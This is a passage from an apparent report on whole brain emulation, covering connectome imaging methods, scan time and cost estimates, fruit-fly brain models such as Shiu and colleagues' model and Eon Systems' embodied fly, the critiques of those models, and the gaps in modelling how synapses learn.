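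Researchers have used LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy, to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex at a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its tracings were about as accurate as those from the best electron microscopy. The method can also show chosen proteins in the same tissue, using antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes. The LICONN team marked proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and found gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy usually misses. Other groups have imaged more than 20 proteins in one sample, but each extra round of staining requires imaging the tissue again.

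Expansion may also reduce the proofreading. In PRISM, a method from the research organisation E11 Bio, viruses make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins. This combination acts as a barcode, so software can recognise a neuron again after a gap of hundreds of micrometres. PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method. However, neurons have to produce the proteins while the animal is alive, so a person who wanted a barcoded brain scan would need the treatment before death. One of the better viruses for delivery through the bloodstream also reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells.

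X-rays penetrate thicker pieces of tissue, so they require less cutting. The SYNAPSE consortium plans to use them to image an entire human brain at 300-nanometre resolution. At its reported speed of one cubic millimetre per minute, this would take a single beamline a little over two years. The images would show cells and long-range fibres, but not synapses. Going from 300 to 10 nanometres multiplies the number of voxels by 30³, or 27,000, and this increase accounts for most of the difficulty of scanning a human brain.

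### The maps so far

The first complete map of a nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge traced the neurons by hand. They combined material from eight worms, so their map doesn't describe any one animal.

Maps of fly brains came almost forty years later. The FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton, published a map of a female fly's brain in 2024. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes a further map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A map of a male fly followed in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, after an earlier preprint, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

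| Published | What the map covers | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm nervous system | About 300 | Complete, but a composite of several animals |
| 2024 | Brain of a female fruit fly (FlyWire) | About 140,000 | Complete and proofread |
| 2024 | About 1 mm³ of human cortex | About 16,000 cells in all | 104 cells proofread at release |
| 2025 | 1 mm³ of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | About 120,000 | About 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
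| June 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of an adult fruit fly | About 160,000 | Complete |
| September 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | About 166,700 | Complete and proofread |

Mapping a complete nervous system still takes a lot of work, even for a male fruit fly. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) reports that researchers cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for more than a year. The team estimates that proofreading took 44 person-years. The finished map has 124.2 million synaptic connections.

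The mouse and human entries map only small pieces of brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same animal's visual cortex. Having activity and wiring data from one animal is unusually useful to modellers. Software found 523 million synapses in the volume, but people have checked only a small fraction of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The human sample came from a patient's epilepsy operation and makes up less than a millionth of a brain.

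The first vertebrate brain to be fully mapped will probably be that of a zebrafish larva, which has around 100,000 neurons. Researchers have already imaged whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, and in 2025 they expected proofreading the maps to take a few more years.

Several American groups are each trying to map about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the whole. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a $150 million programme for such work in 2023. Changes in NIH funding priorities seem to have disrupted one of the largest projects, led from Harvard, in early 2025, although the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support. Researchers estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

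Each of these projects maps one or a few animals of a species. That is enough to learn how fly brains work in general, since their wiring is similar from fly to fly, but it wouldn't be enough to copy an individual, even a fly. Genetically identical flies differ in lasting ways, such as a preference for turning left or right. In mice, experience also changes the wiring, and nobody has measured how much the wiring varies between animals.

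### How long a human scan would take

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty 91-beam microscopes would need roughly four years to image a mouse brain. This is a projection, since nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The calculation starts from a volume of 500 cubic millimetres, which at 10 nanometres per voxel contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels:

5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ 2 × 10⁸ voxels per second = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 years

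A single microscope would therefore need about 80 years of continuous work. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times as large, so it would take

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,000 of these machines running day and night.

Even this figure may be too optimistic, because it is based on 200 million voxels per second, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for real operation. At 100 million, the figure doubles. Elsewhere in the same report, they estimate from an actual project's plans that scanning a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. That is 200 to 250 microscope-years, which would put a human brain at roughly 500,000 to 600,000 microscope-years.

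Fly data suggest that the projection depends heavily on the newer microscopes. Seven microscopes took over a year to image the male fly's nervous system, which has a volume of only 0.054 cubic millimetres. At that rate, imaging a mouse brain would take about 65,000 microscope-years, roughly 800 times the projection. Multi-beam microscopes are much faster, but no one has yet tested their speed over a whole mammalian brain.

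Expansion microscopy currently comes out slower. LICONN imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours, using a standard light microscope. One such microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and so a human brain would need

1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.3 mm³ per year ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

This figure could fall further than the one for electron microscopy, because LICONN's microscope wasn't built for speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels about 56 times as fast. If someone could combine its speed with LICONN's preparation, the total would drop to about 16,000 microscope-years. But so far ExA-SPIM resolves only about 250 nanometres sideways, which is much too coarse for tracing every neuron. Handling the tissue would also be a large job, because expanding 1.2 litres of brain 16-fold in each direction gives almost 5,000 litres of gel.

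Storage is a more manageable problem. The raw images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. The images would need at least 20 million times as much space as the synaptic strengths alone, which would take 100 terabytes. But one compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which could reduce the total to about 20 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues think the largest commercial data centres can already hold several exabytes.

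### What it would cost

The web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as budget thresholds for a whole-brain map, not as price estimates. A budget of $100 billion allows a little over $1 for each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, whereas recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion and a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, $7 billion.

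The summary forecasts a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030. The price fell about 165-fold in the nearly forty years between the worm map and the zebrafish projects, so it would have to fall much faster to drop another 100-fold in about five years.

Better software could provide part of this. PATHFINDER, a recent AI system, reportedly makes proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of an electron microscopy project in mammals. If proofreading were exactly 95% of the cost and became 84 times cheaper, the total would fall to about one-sixteenth. Any further saving would have to come mostly from cheaper preparation and imaging.

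The need for automation is even clearer in human tissue. Experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample that they worked on. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years of full-time work. Even if correction were 84 times faster, it would take almost two million person-years.

The price of the microscopes gives another check. A high-throughput electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If each machine lasted five years, 190,000 microscope-years would require about 38,000 machines, costing roughly $40 billion to $800 billion in total. The $100 billion threshold is towards the lower end of that range, but the range excludes staff, buildings, computing and proofreading. Such instruments can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour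 to run, and at those rates the same scan would cost between $1.7 trillion and $8.4 trillion.

Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper. ExA-SPIM systems cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost $3 billion to $4 billion and could image a human brain in a year. But no existing instrument has both the speed and the resolution that this calculation requires, and extra rounds of staining would raise the cost. On present evidence, $100 billion is a reasonable target for the cost of mapping a human brain, but it is a poor estimate of what the work would cost if it began now.

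### Why the brain can't stay alive

A scan that left the brain intact would avoid much of this work and let researchers correct the emulation by comparing it with the original. But a living brain could not survive any of the methods above. Electron microscopes need thin sections or an exposed surface. For expansion, technicians break down the proteins that hold tissue together and then stretch the tissue in a gel. X-rays have resolved single synapses, but only in frozen samples embedded in a resin that withstands the radiation.

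Visible and infrared light scatter as they pass through living tissue, so microscopes can pick out individual cells in mice only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Even near the surface, ordinary light microscopes can't resolve details smaller than about 250 nanometres, and nobody can expand living brain tissue to get around that limit. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches every part of the brain, but the type that tracks activity averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

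Time is also a problem when scanning a living brain. Fixed tissue stays still for years while microscopes image it, but a living brain moves with every heartbeat and breath, enough that surgeons recording from single neurons need software to correct for the motion. Some of its synapses change within minutes. A slow scan would combine parts of the brain from different moments, and the resulting map might not match the brain at any of them.

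Zanichelli and colleagues call full recordings of the activity of every neuron in a human brain "permanently out of reach". That seems too strong for a claim about all future technology. But a complete synaptic scan of a living brain looks even harder, because synapses are much smaller than neurons.

### What a fixed brain keeps

Fixed tissue doesn't change, so researchers can store it and scan it later with better microscopes. Fixation is in a sense a pause, but nobody can restart the tissue afterwards, so anything that runs again would have to be a model built from the scan.

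The scan also does not capture the brain's full state. Fixation preserves the synapses and many of the molecules, but the voltages and the spikes in transit are lost. An emulation would have to start with some other pattern of activity and settle into a normal one. It could keep the person's long-term memories only if the brain stores them in its lasting structure.

The brain's structure probably holds at least part of what an animal has learned. Experience adds and removes synapses, and hippocampus measurements by Bartol and colleagues showed that a synapse's size, which survives fixation, is closely related to its strength. But even if the record survives in the tissue, we may not be able to read it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring the function of neurons directly from their structure as an unsolved problem, and it is harder when a scan lacks chemical detail.

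The method chosen before a scan determines whether researchers can examine the tissue again. Some electron microscopes destroy each layer to expose the next, so researchers cannot go back if they later find that they needed to image another protein. In array tomography, technicians collect the sections on a wafer or tape and can stain and image them again. Being able to reuse the sections is mainly a convenience for a worm or a fly, since there are plenty of others, but a particular person's brain would be the only specimen.

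## Models built from mapped nervous systems

A connectome lists the connections between neurons but not the rules for what passes along them, so modellers have to add those rules to run it. In the fruit fly, one very simple rule is enough to predict which neurons respond to a taste and whether the animal then extends its mouthparts. The roundworm has far fewer neurons, but its wiring has been less informative. Nobody has built a model of either species that behaves like the whole animal.

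### Running a connectome

Most modellers start with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which an earlier section gave in a simplified form. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a fuller version for an entire fly brain:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is the level to which it returns without input, −52 millivolts (mV). The quantity g is the input from recent spikes that is still acting on the neuron. It fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage leaks back to rest more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron j spikes, g jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

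w_j = ± (number of synapses from j) × 0.275 mV

The sign is plus if neuron j excites its targets and minus if it inhibits them. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes. Then g returns to zero, and the voltage returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose an excitatory neuron makes 100 synapses onto a resting cell, so each of its spikes adds 27.5 mV to g, and two spikes arrive 5 milliseconds apart. In each one-millisecond step, g loses a fifth of its value and v gains one-twentieth of (g − (v − V_rest)).

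| Time (ms) | g (mV) | v (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | A spike arrives |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 | |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 | |
| 5 | 36.5 | −47.9 | Another spike arrives and adds 27.5 to g |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 | |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 | |
| 8 | 0 | −44.3, then −52.0 | The cell passes −45 mV, spikes and resets |

Without the later spike, the voltage would have peaked at about −47.5 mV and drifted back to rest. A single spike would need roughly 160 synapses to fire the cell on its own. An inhibitory neuron with the same 100 synapses would push the voltage below −52 mV, which has no visible effect on a cell that was already silent. This explains some of the model's mistakes.

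### A whole fly brain with one fitted number

Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same threshold, leak and delay, although real fly neurons differ in shape and chemistry. They took the synapse counts from the FlyWire map and used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit. The other values came from earlier research on flies, except the strength of each synapse. They set that at 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, which a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar.

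In each run, the researchers made chosen neurons fire at random times with a set average rate, and recorded which other neurons fired during one simulated second. They repeated each experiment 30 times. With the real wiring, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar neurons did so in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

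They then tested the model's predictions in living flies in which light could switch a chosen type of neuron on or off. One prediction concerned taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to a liking for low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, but even at full strength they couldn't block the response to very strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could. Both results held in real flies. The model also predicted that silencing each of six neurons would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and this was true for five of them.

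Grooming is a more independent test of the model than feeding, because the researchers had used feeding to set its one free parameter. A fly brushes its antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there detect movement. Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of these neurons in the model, and the activity reached all four cell types that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. Two groups of the touch neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses drives aBN1 strongly, a bigger difference than the synapse counts alone would suggest, and recordings from flies confirmed it. Three inhibitory neurons seem to cancel the other group's effect, though this explanation had not yet been tested in flies.

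The model failed on a cell type called Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis when activated. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits part of the feeding pathway, so activating it probably lifts that inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until input reaches it, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also failed on Usnea, a cell type that appears to signal with neuropeptides, small proteins that the model leaves out.

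Some of the model's assumptions matter more than its fitted number. Raising or lowering that number by 30% reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers also assumed that glutamate, a common neurotransmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, always inhibits them. When they assumed instead that it excites them, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

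The model's weights are fixed, so only its activity changes during a run. Storing v and g for the whole brain takes about one megabyte at four bytes per value.

### What the 95% figure measures

Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* quotes a post that credits this model with predicting motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy overall, across 164 predictions. The 95% most likely comes from one experiment that supplied 106 of those predictions.

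In that experiment, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and checked whether the flies lifted the segment that MN9 controls. They compared the results with the model's response to activating the same cells 50 times a second.

| | Flies lifted the segment | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
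| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, most of these neurons have nothing to do with MN9, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that did move the proboscis. This is still a good result for a model with one fitted number, since always answering "no" would identify none of them. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy is 84%.

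The 95% figure therefore describes yes-or-no answers about one movement in flies glued to a glass slide, not the share of a fly's behavior that the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and prefer to compare conditions, such as more and less bitter taste.

### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, points out that scientists still haven't emulated the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information.

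The worm is hard to model partly because most of its neurons don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and so does the signal they send. In the fly model, using the same firing threshold for every neuron makes up for a lot of missing detail. A worm model requires data on how strongly each cell responds to each level of input. The map doesn't show this, nor does it directly show which connections excite and which inhibit.

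Worm neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the worm's anatomy poorly predicted how activity travelled through its nervous system, and they take this as a warning about their own approach. Having only 302 neurons doesn't make the worm much easier to model if each neuron has its own unmeasured response and some signals don't follow the wiring.

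Worm models have nevertheless improved. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a detailed model of part of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. It reproduces the zigzag path worms take towards something attractive. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say the best worm models reproduce "specific behaviors". A faithful emulation would also have to produce the worm's other behaviours, including ones its makers hadn't tuned it for.

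Deng wants to add the chemical identity of every connection and recordings of activity across the whole animal while it behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues describe using light to stimulate neurons throughout the worm and measuring how the others respond. The worm is small enough that measuring every pair of neurons is at least conceivable.

### Filling in the unknowns by training

Modellers can also use a computer to search for missing values. They hold the wiring fixed to match the connectome, and the computer adjusts other properties until the network performs some task well.

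In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), their network covers 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. It has 734 free parameters, compared with one in the model by Shiu and colleagues. Lappalainen's team trained the network to work out how things move in video, without showing it any recordings of neurons. It then predicted how individual cells in living flies respond. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Srini Turaga, one of the researchers, as saying that this gives biologists a first guess "before anyone has to make an experimental measurement".

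The prediction is impressive because the researchers trained the network only to detect motion, yet its neurons also came to behave like the fly's. That would be unlikely if the wiring didn't constrain how the neurons behave.

Cowley and colleagues (2024) instead trained an artificial network on behaviour. They silenced more than a dozen types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recorded how the males' courtship changed. They then trained the network to predict the males' behaviour, switching off the unit that corresponded to each silenced type. This "knockout training" encourages each unit to play the same causal role as its counterpart in the fly, which comes closer to the standard for emulation than matching behaviour alone. But the network's internal wiring did not come from a connectome, so the study provides little evidence about how useful a map is.

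Training also requires the modeller to know what a circuit is for. That is a reasonable requirement for motion detection but much harder to meet for a whole brain. Ila Fiete, who directs a computational neuroscience centre at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that this is the main challenge, because researchers don't know what most of the brain's circuits do.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. A panel beside it shows a flickering brain. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026) quotes Alex Wissner-Gross, one of the founders, describing it as "a copy of a biological brain". The chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" in one post and called it "a real uploaded animal" in another, quoted in Mindplex's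 *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

A few days later the company explained how the system works. Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 model, is now Eon's head of engineering, and his model supplies most of the brain. Eon connected it to NeuroMechFly, a physical model of a fly's body with 87 joints that other researchers had already published. The combined program repeats four steps:

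1. An event in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg or dust landing on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into commands. A neuron called oDN1 sets the walking speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, MN9 starts feeding, and another set starts grooming.
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

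The controllers produce much of the visible behavior. Their makers had already trained them to imitate real flies, so the brain model only has to control when the simulated fly walks and how fast. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon's system includes none of them. Eon also uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain. Eon acknowledges most of these limits. It chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body, and it calls the activity in the visual system, which fills a good part of the brain display, somewhat "decorative".

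Eon published the code for the brain model, which is based on the 2024 paper. The new part was the link between brain and body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon had not released it. In August, *eLife* published *The digital sphinx*, a critical paper about such models, with a review in which one reviewer complained that the company's claims had come without a paper, preprint or code repository. The reviewer overlooked the brain-model code and the company's explanation. But outsiders can't check the result without the link, because hand tuning there could make a poor brain model look good.

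### The critics' case and Eon's reply

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the Substack site Preserving Hope, proposes replacing the whole connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, so it can't show whether the brain model does anything a few lines of code couldn't.

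Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made a similar point by experiment. They connected the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network took the activity of the worm's motor neurons and learned, by trial and error, to move the fly's six legs as a real fly does. The fly body then walked very realistically. Since the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on legs, the separate network must have learned them. Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour does not prove that a brain model is realistic.

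In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Turaga said that a random network might drive Eon's virtual body just as well, and that nobody could tell without more details. Brunton and colleagues say the same of their worm connectome, but they didn't test it. Their reviewers asked them to replace the connectome with a random or shuffled one. One reviewer also suggested that walking may be an unusually easy case, because worms crawl by rhythmic bending and the trained network could have used that rhythm.

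The comparison is a little unfair to Eon. In the sphinx, a trained network reads all of the worm's motor neurons and can learn to use any helpful pattern in their activity. Eon reads particular neurons that earlier experiments had tied to turning, walking or feeding. In the 2024 tests, shuffling the connectome almost always broke the path from sugar to MN9, so the real wiring probably determines when Eon's fly eats, even though it doesn't determine how the legs move. Eon could test this by shuffling the connectome in the full system and publishing the results.

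Andregg's defence is that uploading comes in degrees. The essay argues that, on this view, any model that uses anatomical wiring is a partial upload, including the 2024 brain model before Eon gave it a body, so the word "upload" stops meaning much. This objection is hard to answer. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon says in its technical account that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

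The rest of Eon's claim is reasonable. The company linked a brain model built from a connectome to a simulated body so that each affects the other, and researchers can use the system to study how the two should connect. In this report's terms, it is a partial brain emulation with a body attached.

### Flies that play video games

The September 2026 map of a male fly's nervous system soon led to many amateur experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that engineers were demonstrating the map with the shooting game Doom within days.

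The Doom project, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, is the best documented. For each frame of the game, his program converts brightness into signals for 3,335 of the model's light-sensing neurons and colour into signals for another 811, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). Activity spreads through about 166,700 simulated neurons, and the program converts some of it into turning, moving and shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which in real flies help form memories of unpleasant events. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that the stimulation changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre.

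After thousands of rounds, the model has still not learned to play, and its character fails to survive. Moise (2026) points out in *Creierul unei musculițe a fost cartografiat* that, according to the project's own documentation, changing weights and longer rounds would not be enough to prove learning. An earlier version failed a basic test of conditioning.

Jessica Paquette ran a similar experiment with Super Mario 64, in which Mario jumps repeatedly into a wall. She had an AI model write the code and said she did it for fun. Another developer used the map to steer a virtual fly around Minecraft.

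Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of them, he says, lack a complete loop in which the connectome turns what the fly senses into what it does. The developer of a demonstration using the rhythm game Beat Saber said that the program had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using its visual input. In other projects, the developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own weights until the program played well. Either method can produce good play, but the fly's wiring then contributes little to it.

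Modellers also have to guess or fit the values missing from the map. Mineault still welcomes the experiments, which he thinks could lead to some real science. Wormuth's unsuccessful player may be more informative than the Beat Saber champion, because Wormuth tried to use a learning mechanism from the fly and reported that it hadn't worked.

### How much follows from wiring alone

A fruit fly's wiring and predicted neurotransmitters are enough to work out roughly which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, and often which of them the response depends on. Shiu and colleagues showed this by testing a model on two well-studied circuits that lead almost directly from a sense to a movement. The model probably works best on such circuits. It leaves out hunger, background activity and chemical signals that act over long distances, so it should do worse where a fly's response depends on its internal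 state.

The evidence also covers very short periods. Each of the 2024 simulations lasted one second and began with a silent brain. Eon's fly and the Doom player run for much longer, which is easy for a program, but neither project has published a comparison showing whether the activity after a minute still resembles that of a fly in the same situation.

Success with flies may not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that the wiring itself drives function in flies, whereas function in the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. The 2024 tests also relied on flies having similar wiring, since the researchers used a map of one fly and tested their predictions on others. The results are therefore evidence for a general model of the species, not a model of an individual fly.

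The new male map includes the nerve cord, which makes a stricter test possible. A modeller could let the simulated brain drive the fly's own motor neurons, without a pre-trained walking controller. Brunton and colleagues warn that this would require matching thousands of sensory and motor neurons to the right sensors and muscles, which researchers have only partly done. If a simulated fly built this way walked without any training, and silencing the same neurons made both it and a real fly stumble, a trained controller could no longer explain the result.

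## Learning, chemistry and computing cost

A connectome doesn't show how a brain's wiring would have kept changing if the animal had lived. The fly simulations described earlier were too short to need rules for these changes, but an emulation that has to remember yesterday's conversation needs them.

### Changes from milliseconds to weeks

A memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, groups the changes in the brain that a wiring diagram leaves out by how quickly they happen. The slower changes depend on more complicated chemistry, and researchers understand them less well.

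| Timescale | What happens | How well modellers can describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron adds up its inputs and fires | Well, with equations that have matched recordings for decades |
| Up to a few seconds | A synapse becomes briefly weaker or stronger with use | Fairly well |
| Minutes to hours | A synapse becomes lastingly weaker or stronger | Only for particular laboratory experiments |
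| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Least well |

Even at the scale of milliseconds, modellers can either treat a neuron as a single point or divide it into compartments to capture what happens in its branches. Using compartments takes roughly 100 times as much computing.

In a common model of short-term change, by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, each synapse has a store of transmitter that equals 1 when full. Each spike releases a fixed fraction of what is left, and the store then refills. Suppose the fraction is 0.5 and the store refills with a time constant of half a second. If the store is full, the first spike releases 0.5. A tenth of a second later the store has refilled to 0.59, so a second spike releases about 0.3 and its effect is about 40% weaker. After a few seconds of rest the store is practically full again, so an error in the model's starting level soon disappears.

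Lasting changes don't correct themselves in this way. In one widely used rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one:

Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the delay between the two spikes, and A and τ are constants. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a delay of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by about 0.6%. Rules like this fit experiments in which researchers stimulate cells in a set pattern, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life. The equation also has no term for sleep, stress, hormones or drugs, which all affect memory through chains of enzymes, gene activity and the production of new proteins.

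### Why lasting change is hard to measure

To find out how a synapse learns, researchers need to measure the same synapse before and after it learns. But the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each one only once. They can take repeated electrical measurements from neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not learn as they would in a brain.

The surrounding chemistry is also hard to track. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, and roughly half are classical signalling molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have sensors for only a small share of the brain's chemical signals.

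The memo estimates the cost of filling the gap by taking a very large number of measurements. For each one, technicians would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, chemically fix it after a set time and examine its molecules. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The memo does not settle how many would be enough. The neurons would also need one to three months to mature, regardless of funding.

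Researchers could simulate the chemistry instead, which would show every moment of the process, not just its end. But one recent simulation of a single signalling pathway in a single spine needed about 2,400 processor-core-hours to cover ten seconds. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many pathways, so the memo estimates that one useful simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million. These figures are very rough, and the memo's author says the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices they come from.

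### How an emulation might drift

According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably still think and speak coherently, but its personality, emotions and way of learning would drift from the original's. The argument is based on people's sensitivity to small chemical changes. SSRIs, which are common antidepressants, alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, impair memory formation. Sleep loss also impairs it, partly by disrupting protein production. Changing one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. By contrast, some patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and talk, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing is more robust.

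This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effects of learning rules from other effects. A benzodiazepine, for example, immediately changes how neurons respond and also affects what the person remembers later. The examples also don't show how much error is tolerable. People with either version of the COMT gene are ordinary people, and someone who takes an SSRI for years usually remains recognisable to friends. An emulation with errors this small might still count as a decent copy of an individual, but nobody knows whether the errors would be that small.

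Small errors can also add up. If a faulty rule makes a synapse grow 0.1% too much every hour, after 30 days the synapse will be about twice as strong as it should be. Brains have processes that weaken synapses when a neuron becomes too active, and an emulation that included them might keep its activity stable. But stable activity doesn't guarantee that each synapse has the right strength, so the emulation could still lose its memories.

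The memo gives a more optimistic assessment of the work needed to get the rules right for each new person. It argues that most differences between people lie in their wiring, so researchers would mostly need to discover the rules once. The evidence from COMT is in slight tension with this argument, because it shows that people also differ in their brain chemistry. The memo proposes working out each person's proteins from their genes and adjusting the rules to match, but this would require a molecular simulation far better than any that exists.

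### What a frozen-weight model could still do

A frozen-weight model avoids this kind of drift because its weights never change. According to the memo, the model's behaviour might stay plausible for seconds or minutes. That is long enough for many experiments. Researchers could silence a group of neurons, see how the rest respond, and restart from the same state. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons mentions that running some mental health experiments on a computer first could save resources.

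A frozen human emulation could presumably keep a short question in mind as ongoing activity and answer it, but it would remember nothing of the exchange once that activity died away. It would be unable to hold a conversation lasting an afternoon or do any task that requires learning along the way.

Even the few minutes of emulation are unproven for a human-sized brain. Today's neuron models are less varied than real neurons, and according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), they can "spiral into chaos without intervention". Freezing the weights removes one source of error, but the model must still start with the right weights.

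### Reading strength from structure

Modellers can't rely on recordings for those weights in a large brain. Schons thinks recording every neuron is decades away even for a mouse, so to emulate a human brain, modellers would have to work out most of the weights from a scan of the dead brain.

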